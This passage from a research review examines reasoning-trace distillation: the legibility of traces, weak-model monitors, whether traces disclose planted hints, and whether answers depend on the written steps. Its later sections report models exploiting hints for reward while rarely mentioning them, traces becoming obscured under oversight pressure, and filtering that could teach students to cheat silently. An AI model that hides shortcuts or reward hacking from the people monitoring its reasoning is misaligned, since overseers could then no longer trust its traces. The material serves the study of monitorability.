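DeepSeek's language reward is the share of words in a reasoning trace that are in the target language, so a 1,000-word trace that answers an English question but contains 50 Chinese words would get 0.95. This reward slightly lowered the model's performance. DeepSeek reports that traces often mixed languages during the second round of reinforcement learning, especially when the prompts came in several languages, although the model had already trained on filtered reasoning traces by then. Because DeepSeek used SFT and the language reward together, R1's improvement over R1-Zero can't be attributed to either one alone.

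### What developers filter out

When DeepSeek built its set of 800,000 examples, it dropped reasoning traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. For Qwen3's cold start, the Qwen team removed traces that contained incomprehensible text, showed signs of guesswork, or contradicted their own final answer. Only the filter for incomprehensible text is strictly about legibility, because a guess can be perfectly readable. (Filters like these might also remove written signs of misbehaviour, which the next section takes up.)

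Such filters can lower a student model's scores, as the filter that removes long paragraphs did in the OpenThoughts math experiments. DeepSeek used the same filter but published no comparison with a model trained without it.

### Scoring traces for gibberish

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) had GPT-4o grade the legibility of traces from several reasoning models, with higher scores for less legible text. R1 answered 100 GPQA Diamond questions three times each, with the answer options removed to make them harder. The average scores were 4.59 for R1-Zero, 4.30 for R1, 3.78 for QwQ and about 3.3 for R1's distilled students, as quoted in the discussion under *The unintelligibility is ours*, an essay on readable reasoning. On these figures, DeepSeek's repairs improved legibility very little, and the students wrote more legibly than R1 did.

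The R1 figure turned out to depend on who was running the model. Jose had used a service that passes requests on to companies hosting open models, and the R1 requests had gone to a host called Targon. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist ran Jose's code again with a different host, Novita:

| Host | Average illegibility | Scores of 7 or more | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
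|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose's data) | 4.31 | 20.3% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Novita (rerun) | 2.28 | 0% | 40.5% | 28.8% |

Targon and Novita, the two hosts, seem to have stored the model's parameters at the same reduced precision, so precision doesn't explain the difference between them. The accuracy figures suggest that Targon's copy was faulty. On the questions that had produced the least legible traces on Targon, 78% of its answers were incorrect, compared with 48% of Novita's. The remaining answers were partially correct.

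Jose accepted that bad hosting had contaminated the results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He also said the grader had inflated some scores for text that was legible but hard to follow. He maintained that garbled reasoning might still help a model somewhat, though less than clear reasoning would. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also describes trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and the limits of using language models to detect it.

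The rerun covered only R1, so the other models' scores may have the same problem. R1's new average of 2.28 is below its students' 3.3, which reverses their order, but the scores come from different hosts, so the comparison is weak evidence. The rerun does show that a properly hosted R1 writes readable traces even on hard science questions.

### Whether a weaker model can use the trace

A reasoning trace can be free of gibberish and still skip steps that a weaker reader needs. To measure this, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 traces from 12 open reasoning models on contest mathematics, GPQA and logic questions from the LSAT, a law-school entrance exam. For the problems that all 12 models had solved, they cut each trace off at many points and asked two small models, Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B,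 to finish the solution.

Their main measure, first-order transfer utility, is the weak models' average accuracy over all the cut-off points:

$$\mathrm{FOTU} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mu(x)$$

Here μ(x) is the weak models' accuracy after reading the first x% of the steps, and X is the set of percentages tested. Suppose a weak model scores 20%, 40%, 70% and 90% after reading a quarter, half, three quarters and all of one model's traces. The result is 55%. If another model's traces give 20%, 20%, 20% and 90% because the useful part comes only at the end, the result is 37.5%.

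Roytburg and colleagues also ranked the models on shortness, repetition and backtracking. Six of the twelve are shown here, with 1 the best rank:

| Model | Accuracy | Shortness | Little repetition | Little backtracking | Help to weak models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81% | 4 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| DeepSeek's 32-billion student | 68% | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
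| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

The paper's abstract states that reasoning traces from the highest-performing models help weak models least. That fits gpt-oss-120b, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and R1 are among the four most accurate models and rank first and third in helping weak models. Accuracy has a correlation of only −0.39 with how much the traces help, while trace length has a correlation of +0.68. The ranking stays broadly similar after a correction for length, and it also holds up when cut-off traces that already mention the answer are excluded.

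The measure has some practical value for oversight. Roytburg and colleagues also used weak models as monitors to judge whether a trace's answer was correct. They scored the monitors by F1, which is high only when a monitor catches most of the wrong traces and raises few false alarms. On math traces with a deliberately inserted error, the monitors scored 0.90 for R1 and 0.83 for gpt-oss-120b. On traces with natural errors, they scored 0.85 for R1 but only 0.47 for gpt-oss-120b. For GPQA, the link between helpfulness and monitoring disappeared after a correction for length, probably because a small model lacks the knowledge to check a claim about chemistry, for example.

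Roytburg and colleagues don't compare distilled models with models trained by reinforcement learning, and their rankings don't show a difference between the two groups. OpenReasoning-32B, which NVIDIA trained on traces from a later version of R1, ranks second, while DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size ranks tenth. The most visible difference between these two models is that OpenReasoning-32B writes longer traces, the longest of all twelve models.

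Traces that help a weak model when it reads them aren't always the best ones to train it on. Li, Xi and colleagues trained better student models on traces from gpt-oss-120b than on traces from a later version of R1, yet gpt-oss-120b ranks eight places below R1 here.

### Traces that people find readable

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, asked whether good training traces are also the ones people find easy to follow. They used CoTemp QA, whose questions ask, for example, where a person was working during the same years as another job. A passage supplies the dates. They trained students on four kinds of trace:

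- R1's own traces, from questions it had answered correctly
- summaries of those traces by GPT-4o-mini
- explanations of those traces, also by GPT-4o-mini
- short traces built by rule, which name the type of time relation and quote the relevant fact

R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for every student except Qwen3-8B, and the rule-built traces gave the lowest. The researchers recruited 100 people to rate readability and split them into four groups of 25. Each group rated five examples of one kind of trace on a five-point scale.

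| Rating | R1's traces | Summaries | Explanations | Rule-built traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Understood why the model reached its answer | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

The ranking of traces by readability is nearly the reverse of their ranking by usefulness for training. But R1's clarity scores are still above the middle of the scale, so people found its traces more tiring than incomprehensible. The questions also need only a simple lookup, so a long trace is bound to seem laborious. On a contest problem, a two-line trace might be just as hard to follow. A developer can avoid part of the conflict by training on the long traces and showing users a summary.

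In a separate experiment, Bhambri and colleagues varied whether the traces were correct. They built pairs of short traces with the same layout, one correct and one with the wrong category and facts, and followed both with the right answer. They used two more question sets, MARCO (web search queries) and bAbI (simple reading puzzles).

| Test | Student | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
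|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Training on correct traces gave better results than training on incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons and worse results in three. Even after training on correct traces, student models often wrote a wrong trace and then gave the right answer. On bAbI, this happened in about 72% of cases, while the trace and the answer were both right in 23%.

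Bhambri and colleagues conclude that whether a trace is correct doesn't reliably predict whether the answer is. That is true of these tasks, but they hardly needed traces, since training on answers alone beat training on correct traces in five of the seven rows. The contents of a trace can't matter much if the student doesn't use it. The two smaller models, when trained on incorrect traces, also quoted the right fact in 57% and 74% of the CoTemp questions, so they had not fully learned the errors. Errors matter more in mathematics, where the answer depends on the steps, as Chandra and colleagues' experiment with flawed solutions showed.

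### Whether reinforcement learning undoes it

RLVR rewards correct answers, so a model's reasoning can drift into odd language without losing reward as long as the answer is right. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from the autumn 2025 round of the research programme SPAR, tested for this drift in models that already wrote readable traces. The researchers applied reinforcement learning on math problems to DeepSeek's distilled models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and another model graded legibility from 0 to 100.

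The traces mostly stayed readable at ordinary settings. The main exception came from raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often. On grade-school problems, with a temperature of 1.5 and a small bonus for variety, the 1.5-billion-parameter student filled its traces with fragments of code and foreign words, while its accuracy held steady or rose. Little or none of this appeared at 1.3 or without the bonus. In a longer run on about 64,000 harder problems, a temperature of 1.5 produced nonsense even without the bonus, and some remained in later samples at a normal temperature.

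A reader could still pick out the reasoning steps among the junk tokens. In one trace, the student model correctly subtracted $240 from $800 and divided the remainder by $80, with junk tokens scattered around the calculations. The model seems to have learned to ignore these tokens rather than use them to reason.

Rewarding short reasoning didn't produce a private code either. When the researchers rewarded the 7-billion-parameter student for staying close to 50 tokens, it mostly stopped doing useful work and padded its text to exactly that length. With a gentler schedule, traces shrank to about 180 tokens and stayed generally legible, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. The models were small and the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters, so larger runs could turn out differently.

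Larger models do pick up shorthand. *The unintelligibility is ours* examines traces from DeepSeek-V3.2, which DeepSeek trained with a penalty for length and a reward for consistent language. As a trace goes on, the model drops verbs and spaces and occasionally slips into Chinese. One passage took 92 tokens with abbreviated animal names and 89 with the names written out, which is evidence against the shorthand being an efficient new code. "Dog" is a single token, while "Dg" is two. One Chinese phrase contained a typing error that people make with a phonetic keyboard. The essay argues that the model is imitating hurried human notes. That explains these examples well, though notes can be hard for anyone but their writer to follow.

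The strangest published traces come from OpenAI's o3, with phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". SFT may have made them worse. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research saw o3's traces at several stages of training and thinks the most likely cause of the decline was the SFT stage of its safety training, according to a comment on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*. In the discussion of the essay on DeepSeek-V3.2, a participant familiar with o3's earlier traces similarly says that reinforcement learning had shifted the meanings of words, but that the extreme repetition came mostly with safety training. Outsiders can't check this, because OpenAI has released few full traces. The comment that relays Schoen's view also notes that o3 did better in a comparison of monitorability than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose traces are far more readable, so odd wording doesn't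 always stop an overseer from detecting what a model is doing.

On this evidence, SFT on readable traces gives a model a readable starting style, and moderate reinforcement learning can leave that style largely intact. To settle the question, a study could give the same reinforcement learning to one base model with and without this SFT and measure the legibility of both versions throughout, but none of these studies did so.

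### Whether an unreadable style passes to the student

There is strong reason to expect a student model to inherit language mixing from its training traces, because the training loss covers the strange tokens along with the rest. If 5% of the traces switch to Chinese midway, a student that fitted the data perfectly would also switch in 5% of its own traces on similar questions. Filtering or rewriting the traces changes what the student learns to copy.

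Student models pick up other features of a teacher's style, including the length of its reasoning traces and, in R1's case, a tendency to jump between ideas. In the rankings by Roytburg and colleagues, OpenReasoning-32B is within two places of R1 on length, repetition, backtracking and how much their traces help weaker models. DeepSeek's own student is much less like R1, so training on a teacher's traces doesn't guarantee a close match.

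Some participants in the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours* suspect that odd language persisted in later OpenAI models because they may have been trained partly on o3's traces and learned its vocabulary. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained these models, so this is a guess. The discussion also quotes Apollo Research's finding that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens in OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. Training on o3's traces alone wouldn't explain such a large rise between two later models.

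A direct test would train two copies of a student on the same solutions, one in the teacher's raw wording and one in a cleaned-up version, and then score the readability of both students' traces on new problems. None of these works did this. DeepSeek could have used R1-Zero's raw traces and their rewritten versions, but it published no student trained on the raw ones.

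## Whether the reasoning reflects what produced the answer

A clear and correct trace can still hide where the answer came from, as when a model copies "6 packs" from a note in the pencil problem's prompt. Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for several properties that need separate tests. Disclosure is whether the trace mentions what influenced the answer. To test it, researchers plant an influence such as the note, check whether the answer changes, and look for a mention in the trace. Reliance is whether the answer depends on the written steps, and the test is to alter or cut the trace and see whether the answer changes too. Truth is whether the steps are correct, which a person or another model checks one step at a time. Strictly, only disclosure and reliance concern faithfulness, but anyone who reads or reuses a trace also needs it to be true. The three can come apart, as these invented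 traces show:

| How the model got 6 packs | Trace | Disclosure | Reliance | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the note | "100 − 31 = 69, and 69 / 12 = 5.75, so 6." | No | No | Yes |
| Copied the note | "The note says 6, and 69 / 12 = 5.75 agrees." | Yes | No | Yes |
| Worked it out, with a slip | "100 − 31 = 69, and 69 / 12 = 5.25, so 6." | Nothing to disclose | Yes | No |

### Whether the trace mentions what influenced the answer

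Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, planted hints in questions for 12 open-weight reasoning models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. The 498 multiple-choice questions came from MMLU and GPQA Diamond. Each model answered each question once without a hint and then six more times, each time with a different hint pointing to the same wrong option. The hints were:

- a Stanford professor believes the answer is C
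- the model itself chose C in an earlier conversation
- an answer key in the question's metadata lists C
- the automatic grader expects C
- someone got C from the answer key without authorisation
- the options appear in a new order, with the target first

The five hints written in words made a model switch to the hinted option 10,276 times. For each switch, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace openly depended on the hint. The disclosure rate is

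$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{switches where the trace acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

Young also used a second method, which searched for telltale words and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| Model | Parameters | Training, as Young lists it | Disclosure, Claude as judge | Disclosure, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
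| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 685 billion | RL | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | RL | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Think | 32 billion | RL and SFT | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 196 billion | RL | 75.3% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | RL | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 230 billion | RL | 73.1% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | RL | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 21 billion | RL and SFT | 62.8% | 75.1% |
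| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 9 billion | RL and SFT | 60.9% | 67.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 7 billion | RL and SFT | 56.9% | 80.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 32 billion | RL | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | Undisclosed | RL | 39.7% | 37.1% |

The number of parameters a model uses per token explained only 7% of the variation in disclosure, and two models with 32 billion parameters differed by 25 points. Young concludes that training method and model family matter more than size. The evidence for family is that the newer DeepSeek and Qwen models disclosed more than the older ones.

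The evidence on how training method affects disclosure is thin. With Claude as judge, the models listed with RL alone average 70% and those listed with both SFT and RL average 65%, a small difference given the spread within each group. The labels are also rough, since R1 is listed with RL alone but went through two rounds of SFT on reasoning traces. One of Young's examples compares the two Olmo models, which differ in size as well as version. Young labels none of the twelve models as distilled, so the study can't show whether SFT on a teacher's traces raises or lowers disclosure.

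How often models disclosed a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. They disclosed the claim about their own earlier answer in 35.5% of cases and the professor's opinion in 53.9%, but the grader hint in 77.7% and the unauthorised answer key in 79.4%. The higher rates for the last two are somewhat reassuring for an overseer looking for rule-breaking. Young also cites a study of R1 on logic puzzles in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and under 2% of helpful ones.

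All these rates depend on what counts as disclosure. For the professor hint, the rate was 97.3% with a keyword search, which accepts any mention of the professor, and 53.9% with Claude, which looked for traces that used the professor's opinion as a reason. Switching methods also moves Qwen3.5-27B from seventh place to first and the larger Olmo model from third to ninth. Any mention may be enough for an overseer who only needs a reason to look closer, so the lower rate isn't necessarily the better one.

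The wording of the hints may matter just as much. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues, who devised the six hint types, measured 39% for R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young later measured 74.8% for R1 with more explicit hints, one of which told the model to use the information.

That earlier work also tested reinforcement learning. According to Young's summary, rewarding correct answers improved disclosure modestly and then stopped helping. When training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Rewarding only the answer does not directly encourage a model to disclose where the answer came from.

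Models also tend to acknowledge hints in the reasoning trace but not in the final answer. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of Young's traces acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, though a final answer to a multiple-choice question may be too short to mention the hint. Either way, a developer who trains a student on final answers alone, or an overseer who reads only those, loses most of these acknowledgments.

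### Whether the answer depends on the written steps

Reliance on written reasoning is easiest to measure when every correct step is known in advance. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, had 25 open-weight models track four letters in four numbered boxes through 2 to 24 swaps, writing out the full arrangement after each swap. Xin then replaced one written arrangement with a wrong but possible one and let the model continue.

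Suppose the boxes start as A B C D. Swapping boxes 1 and 2 gives B A C D, and swapping 2 and 3 gives B C A D. Xin might change the first result to D A C B. A model that relies on its written steps will then swap boxes 2 and 3 and answer D C A B. One that has tracked the letters internally could ignore the edit and still answer B C A D.

Larger models followed the edits more often. The table shows how often Qwen3 models did so, counting only problems where their own unedited steps had been correct up to the point of the edit, because a model that can't do the swaps can't follow an edit either.

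| Parameters | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 39% | 44% |
| 1.7 billion | 58% | 86% |
| 4 billion | 93% | 91% |
| 8 billion | 93% | 94% |
| 14 billion | 97% | 100% |

Post-training, which is everything a developer does after pretraining, changed reliance by less than 3 points in models with 4 billion or more parameters. The difference was large at 1.7 billion parameters, but the post-trained model was also more capable, getting 93% of its steps right compared with 53% for the model without post-training. Across all 25 models, reliance and step accuracy had a correlation of 0.99. Models repaired an edit and returned to the right arrangement at most 6% of the time.

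The comparison doesn't isolate distillation, because post-training combines several kinds of training. Xin also turned off Qwen3's thinking mode, so the models wrote short steps in a set format instead of the long traces that distillation teaches. The task itself also makes models rely on written steps. Without them, every capable model did no better than chance (1 in 24) on problems with four or more swaps. With only two swaps, the post-trained Qwen3 models' accuracy without steps rose from 9% at the smallest size to 58% at the largest. Xin expects reliance on short traces to fall as models learn to do such problems internally. This would explain why earlier studies of ordinary tasks found that larger models often depend less on their traces. It also fits Bhambri and colleagues' finding that student models trained on simple reading puzzles usually wrote a wrong trace and then gave the right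 answer.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, come closer to isolating distillation because they compared three of DeepSeek's distilled models with Qwen2.5 chat models of the same sizes. At the end of each reasoning step, they converted the model's activations into a probability for the correct answer. They counted the model as committed once this probability passed 0.3, and checked whether the answer had appeared in the trace by then. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, whether the model was committed matched whether the answer had appeared on 61.9% of steps.

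In 58% of the disagreements, the model had already settled, and its internal probability hardly changed as the trace continued. When Li and colleagues replaced the text of such steps, accuracy stayed the same. So part of a typical trace is not needed for the answer, though other parts may be.

Distillation had no consistent effect on this timing. Agreement was 72.4% for the 7-billion-parameter chat model and 71.9% for the student. It rose from 50.1% to 55.7% at 14 billion parameters and fell from 66.3% to 55.7% at 32 billion, with nearly all of the fall on MMLU-Pro. The kind of disagreement also changed at 32 billion. Steps written after the answer had settled dropped from 57.6% of the total to 37.4%, while cases where the internal signal strongly contradicted the trace rose from 7.1% to 28.9%. An overseer who had learned to spot padding in the chat model's traces would need to look for other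 problems in the student's.

These pairs aren't perfectly matched. Li and colleagues point out that the R1 pipeline combines reinforcement learning, SFT and distillation, although the students had only SFT. The 7-billion-parameter student also started from the math version of Qwen2.5 rather than the general one.

#### SFT as a remedy for idle traces

RLVR can produce traces that do no work at all. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this by cutting a trace at each token and forcing the model to answer. If p_k is the probability of the model's final answer after k tokens and p_T the probability after the whole trace, the causal importance of reasoning is

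$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the gap between two probabilities that is zero when they are equal. Suppose the model gives its final answer a probability of 0.1 for the first three quarters of the trace and 0.9 from then on. With natural logarithms, the gap between 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.37, so the score is 0.28. If the probability is 0.9 from the start, the score is zero. A trace that solves the problem early and spends the rest of its length checking also scores low, which is a limitation of the measure.

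A second measure, sufficiency, tests whether the trace contains enough information to stand alone. GPT-4o-mini receives the trace with the answer removed, once with the question and once without. The trace counts as sufficient if the model gives the same answer both times.

Yu and colleagues applied RLVR to Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. On the puzzles where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer directly scored about 5 points higher than one trained to reason first. On the others, the model trained to reason first scored 18 points higher. The model had evidently learned to solve some puzzles without needing its reasoning trace, and rewarding correct answers did not make it use the trace.

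As a remedy, they tried SFT before the reinforcement learning. They picked eight puzzles on which both measures had been close to zero, and had OpenAI's o3-mini write solutions as if teaching a student. The SFT covered only the traces, not the answers. These are approximate values at the end of reinforcement learning:

| o3-mini traces used in SFT | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
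| 0 | 0.05 | Under 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without SFT to between 50% and 63% with the larger datasets. On a matrix puzzle, the model had previously restated the task in general terms. After SFT and reinforcement learning, it wrote out the matrix after each operation, so it could use the result in later steps.

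This is the best evidence that distillation can make answers depend more on the reasoning, but it comes from small models, tiny datasets and puzzles chosen because the answers hadn't depended on the traces. Yu and colleagues found an alternative to SFT that needs no teacher. When they added either measure to the reward, both measures improved and accuracy held steady.

The form of the SFT data also affects whether the reasoning matches the answer. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to play chess by SFT and then reinforcement learning. One version of the SFT data gave only the best move in each position, and another gave the best sequence of four to six moves. Both led to similar playing strength, but the model trained on single moves went on to write reasoning that was inconsistent with the move it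 chose, while the one trained on sequences wrote reasoning that matched. The first model had probably learned to choose a move without intermediate steps, and reinforcement learning then added text around a choice it could already make. A chess engine supplied the moves, so this is only indirect evidence about traces from a teacher model.

The length of training may also matter. Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, trained small models from scratch to write a trace and then an answer about made-up facts. Early on, the models often answered correctly while skipping or contradicting steps. With more training, the traces became consistent with the answers. If distilled students go through the same phase, a short SFT run could leave them in it.

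### Whether the steps are true

After distillation, a student can give better answers even though more of its reasoning steps are false. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on DeepSeek-V3.2's solutions to MedQA, a set of questions styled after the US medical licensing exam. They split one trace per test question into steps. Another model, Kimi-K2.6, judged only whether the facts in each step were right, given the question and the correct answer but not the rest of the trace. It was told to ignore tone and confidence.

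To see whether the teacher mattered, Jiang and colleagues trained a second copy on solutions from Qwen3-14B, a weaker teacher than DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Qwen3-8B | Majority vote of 64 answers | Steps judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.7% | 30.6% |
| After training on the weaker teacher's solutions | 78.8% | 41.1% |
| After training on DeepSeek-V3.2's solutions | 84.4% | 50.3% |

The stronger teacher produced both the larger gain and the larger loss. Its own solutions had errors in 17.3% of steps, so the student didn't simply copy the teacher's mistakes.

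The percentage of wrong steps rose partly because the student wrote shorter solutions with fewer correct steps. The number of correct steps fell from 7,081 to 4,058, while the number of wrong steps rose by about a third, from 3,117 to 4,113. To check that the result wasn't caused by how they divided the text, Jiang and colleagues also used equal blocks of words, and the error rate still rose, from 59.1% to 77.3%.

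The answers could improve because choosing among a few options is much easier for a model than explaining the choice. Training corrected 159 wrong majority votes and made 40 right ones wrong. In 123 of the 159, the correct option had already been the student's second most common answer, so a small change was enough for the student to pick it. To write like an expert, the student needed medical facts that it didn't reliably know. This fits the earlier finding that students readily learn how a teacher arranges its reasoning.

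Before writing anything, the student gave its eventual answer a probability of 0.64, down from 0.75 before training, so it wasn't just justifying a choice it had already made. Its answers seem to have depended on the trace at least as much as before training, although the trace became less true.

A model may misjudge medical facts, so a clinical expert also reviewed 150 steps without knowing which model had written them. The expert found errors in 27.4% of the untrained model's steps, 40.7% of the student's and 2.4% of the teacher's. The size of the gap is uncertain with so few steps, but the models rank in the same order as they did under Kimi-K2.6. Two other judge models found errors in 17.3% and 26.0% of the student's steps, far below Kimi-K2.6's figure, but both still found more errors after training than before. The evidence that errors increased with training is therefore much stronger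 than the evidence that half of the student's steps are wrong.

Some of the error rate came from showing the judge the correct answer, since a judge who knows the answer may mark down a reasonable alternative diagnosis. When the judge saw the answer, errors rose especially sharply in steps that weigh possible diagnoses, from 31.1% to 61.8%. On 500 questions judged without the answer, errors in these steps rose only from 33.2% to 43.3%, but errors across all steps still rose substantially, from 28.8% to 46.2%.

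The effect varied with the student and the subject:

| Student and test | Correct answers | Steps judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, MedQA | 74.6% → 80.8% | 31.5% → 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, MedQA | 81.8% → 84.2% | 22.8% → 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 66.8% → 73.6% | 31.2% → 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B, MedQA | 48.6% → 67.6% | 56.5% → 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 92.4% → 92.6% | 6.7% → 11.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 92.6% → 94.6% | 9.2% → 8.6% |

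The effect was absent on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, presumably because the explanations are short and the student already knew the material. On GSM8K the error rate rose, but the teacher's own steps were also wrong more often than the untrained student's (8.8% against 6.7%).

The effect was reversed for Mistral-7B, the weakest student. Jiang and colleagues think it still had basic skills to learn from the teacher's solutions. The improvement is doubtful because the judge couldn't classify 14.9% of this student's steps after training, compared with 0.1% before. If all of those steps were wrong, the error rate would be about 57%, the same as before training.

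In the medical experiment, the trained student's solutions averaged about seven steps, and the training adjusted only a small set of added parameters. The result may not apply to datasets with long traces, like OpenThoughts3, because a model can catch its own errors in a longer trace. But it shows that better answers don't guarantee better traces, which matters when one student's traces become another's training data. Choosing traces with correct answers doesn't solve this problem, because the share of wrong steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5% even on questions that the model answered correctly both before and after training.

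### How filtering could teach silence

Developers usually select traces for correct answers and often for tidy reasoning, which could arguably teach a student not to disclose misbehaviour. A teacher may sometimes take a shortcut, such as copying a leaked answer or writing code that passes only the tests it can see. The answer check would accept these traces along with the legitimate ones. A filter for tidy reasoning would then disproportionately remove traces that mention the shortcut, because an admission can look like guesswork or confusion. The Qwen team, for instance, dropped traces with signs of guesswork. Most of the remaining shortcut traces would not mention the shortcut, and SFT would train the student on every token of them.

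Suppose that 100 of 1,000 traces use a leaked answer, and 60 of those say so. A filter removes 50 of the 60 admissions and nothing else. Of the 50 shortcuts left, only 10 are disclosed, so the disclosure rate has fallen from 60% to 20%. In general, if a share d of the shortcuts are disclosed and the filter removes a share r of those, the new rate is

$$d' = \frac{d(1-r)}{d(1-r) + (1-d)}$$

The same example also limits the argument. Filtering leaves all 40 silent shortcuts in the data, so a student that copied the data exactly would cheat silently about as often as before and openly less often. The greater risk is that reinforcement learning later rewards the shortcut, and the student may then repeat the silent version because it has mostly seen that one. The developer also has fewer admissions to find when inspecting the data, and could underestimate how often the teacher cheats.

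The closest experimental evidence concerns traces that a model writes when it already has the answer. When a teacher model can't solve a problem, some developers show it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. Magister and colleagues did something similar in 2022 when they gave PaLM the correct answers. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of training on such traces. Qwen3-8B wrote traces for 935 math problems under different instructions. The researchers kept only traces with correct answers and trained a fresh copy of the model on each set.

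| How Qwen3-8B wrote the training traces | Student's score on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Without seeing the answer | 95.1% |
| With the answer, told to reason towards it | 78.9% |
| With the answer, told to derive it first | 90.7% |
| With the answer, told to use it as a final check | 93.7% |

The model scored 95.2% before fine-tuning. Training on honest traces left that score unchanged, while training on traces that reasoned towards a known answer lowered it by 16 points. On AIME, the gap between the two fine-tuned models was 27 points. Every trace had the correct answer, so checking answers couldn't separate the good sets from the bad.

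The students also learned to write as if they already knew the answer. When the model could see the answer and reasoned towards it, 47.4% of its traces stated the answer in the first fifth of the text, compared with 26.6% otherwise. On new problems without a visible answer, the students trained on these two kinds of traces did this 48.7% and 36.5% of the time, respectively. Traces that stated the answer early caused most of the harm. A student trained only on those scored 64.2%, and one trained only on the rest scored 86.2%.

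This supports the claims that an answer check accepts traces that hide where the answer came from, and that students pick up a way of writing from those traces. It doesn't establish the argument's remaining link. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy and the position of the answer, not whether a student admits to using a hint, and they didn't filter out admissions. None of the hint tests compared students trained on filtered and unfiltered traces. Xin cites related reinforcement learning work by OpenAI's Bowen Baker and colleagues, in which pressure on the content of traces led models to obscure their reasoning. Filtering is a weaker pressure of the same kind, because it favours some traces for how they look. Reward hacking learned from filtered data, which the next section covers, is a separate risk because a student can learn to cheat whether or not it admits to it.

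Developers could reduce the risk by filtering questions instead of individual traces. OpenThoughts3 has up to 16 answers per question, and if one of them mentions a leaked answer, the others may rely on it without mentioning it. Dropping all the answers to that question would remove those traces too, but would also discard some solutions that didn't use the leaked answer.

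## Behaviours that pass from teacher to student

SFT on reasoning traces can change behaviour that the developer did not mean to change. A student can lose the effects of earlier safety training, even when every trace is about mathematics and the teacher behaves well. It can also pick up a trait from its teacher, such as a readiness to cheat, that nobody would notice by reading the training data. Training on examples of good behaviour can often restore lost safety behaviour, but a developer has to discover an acquired trait before correcting it.

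### Losing refusals

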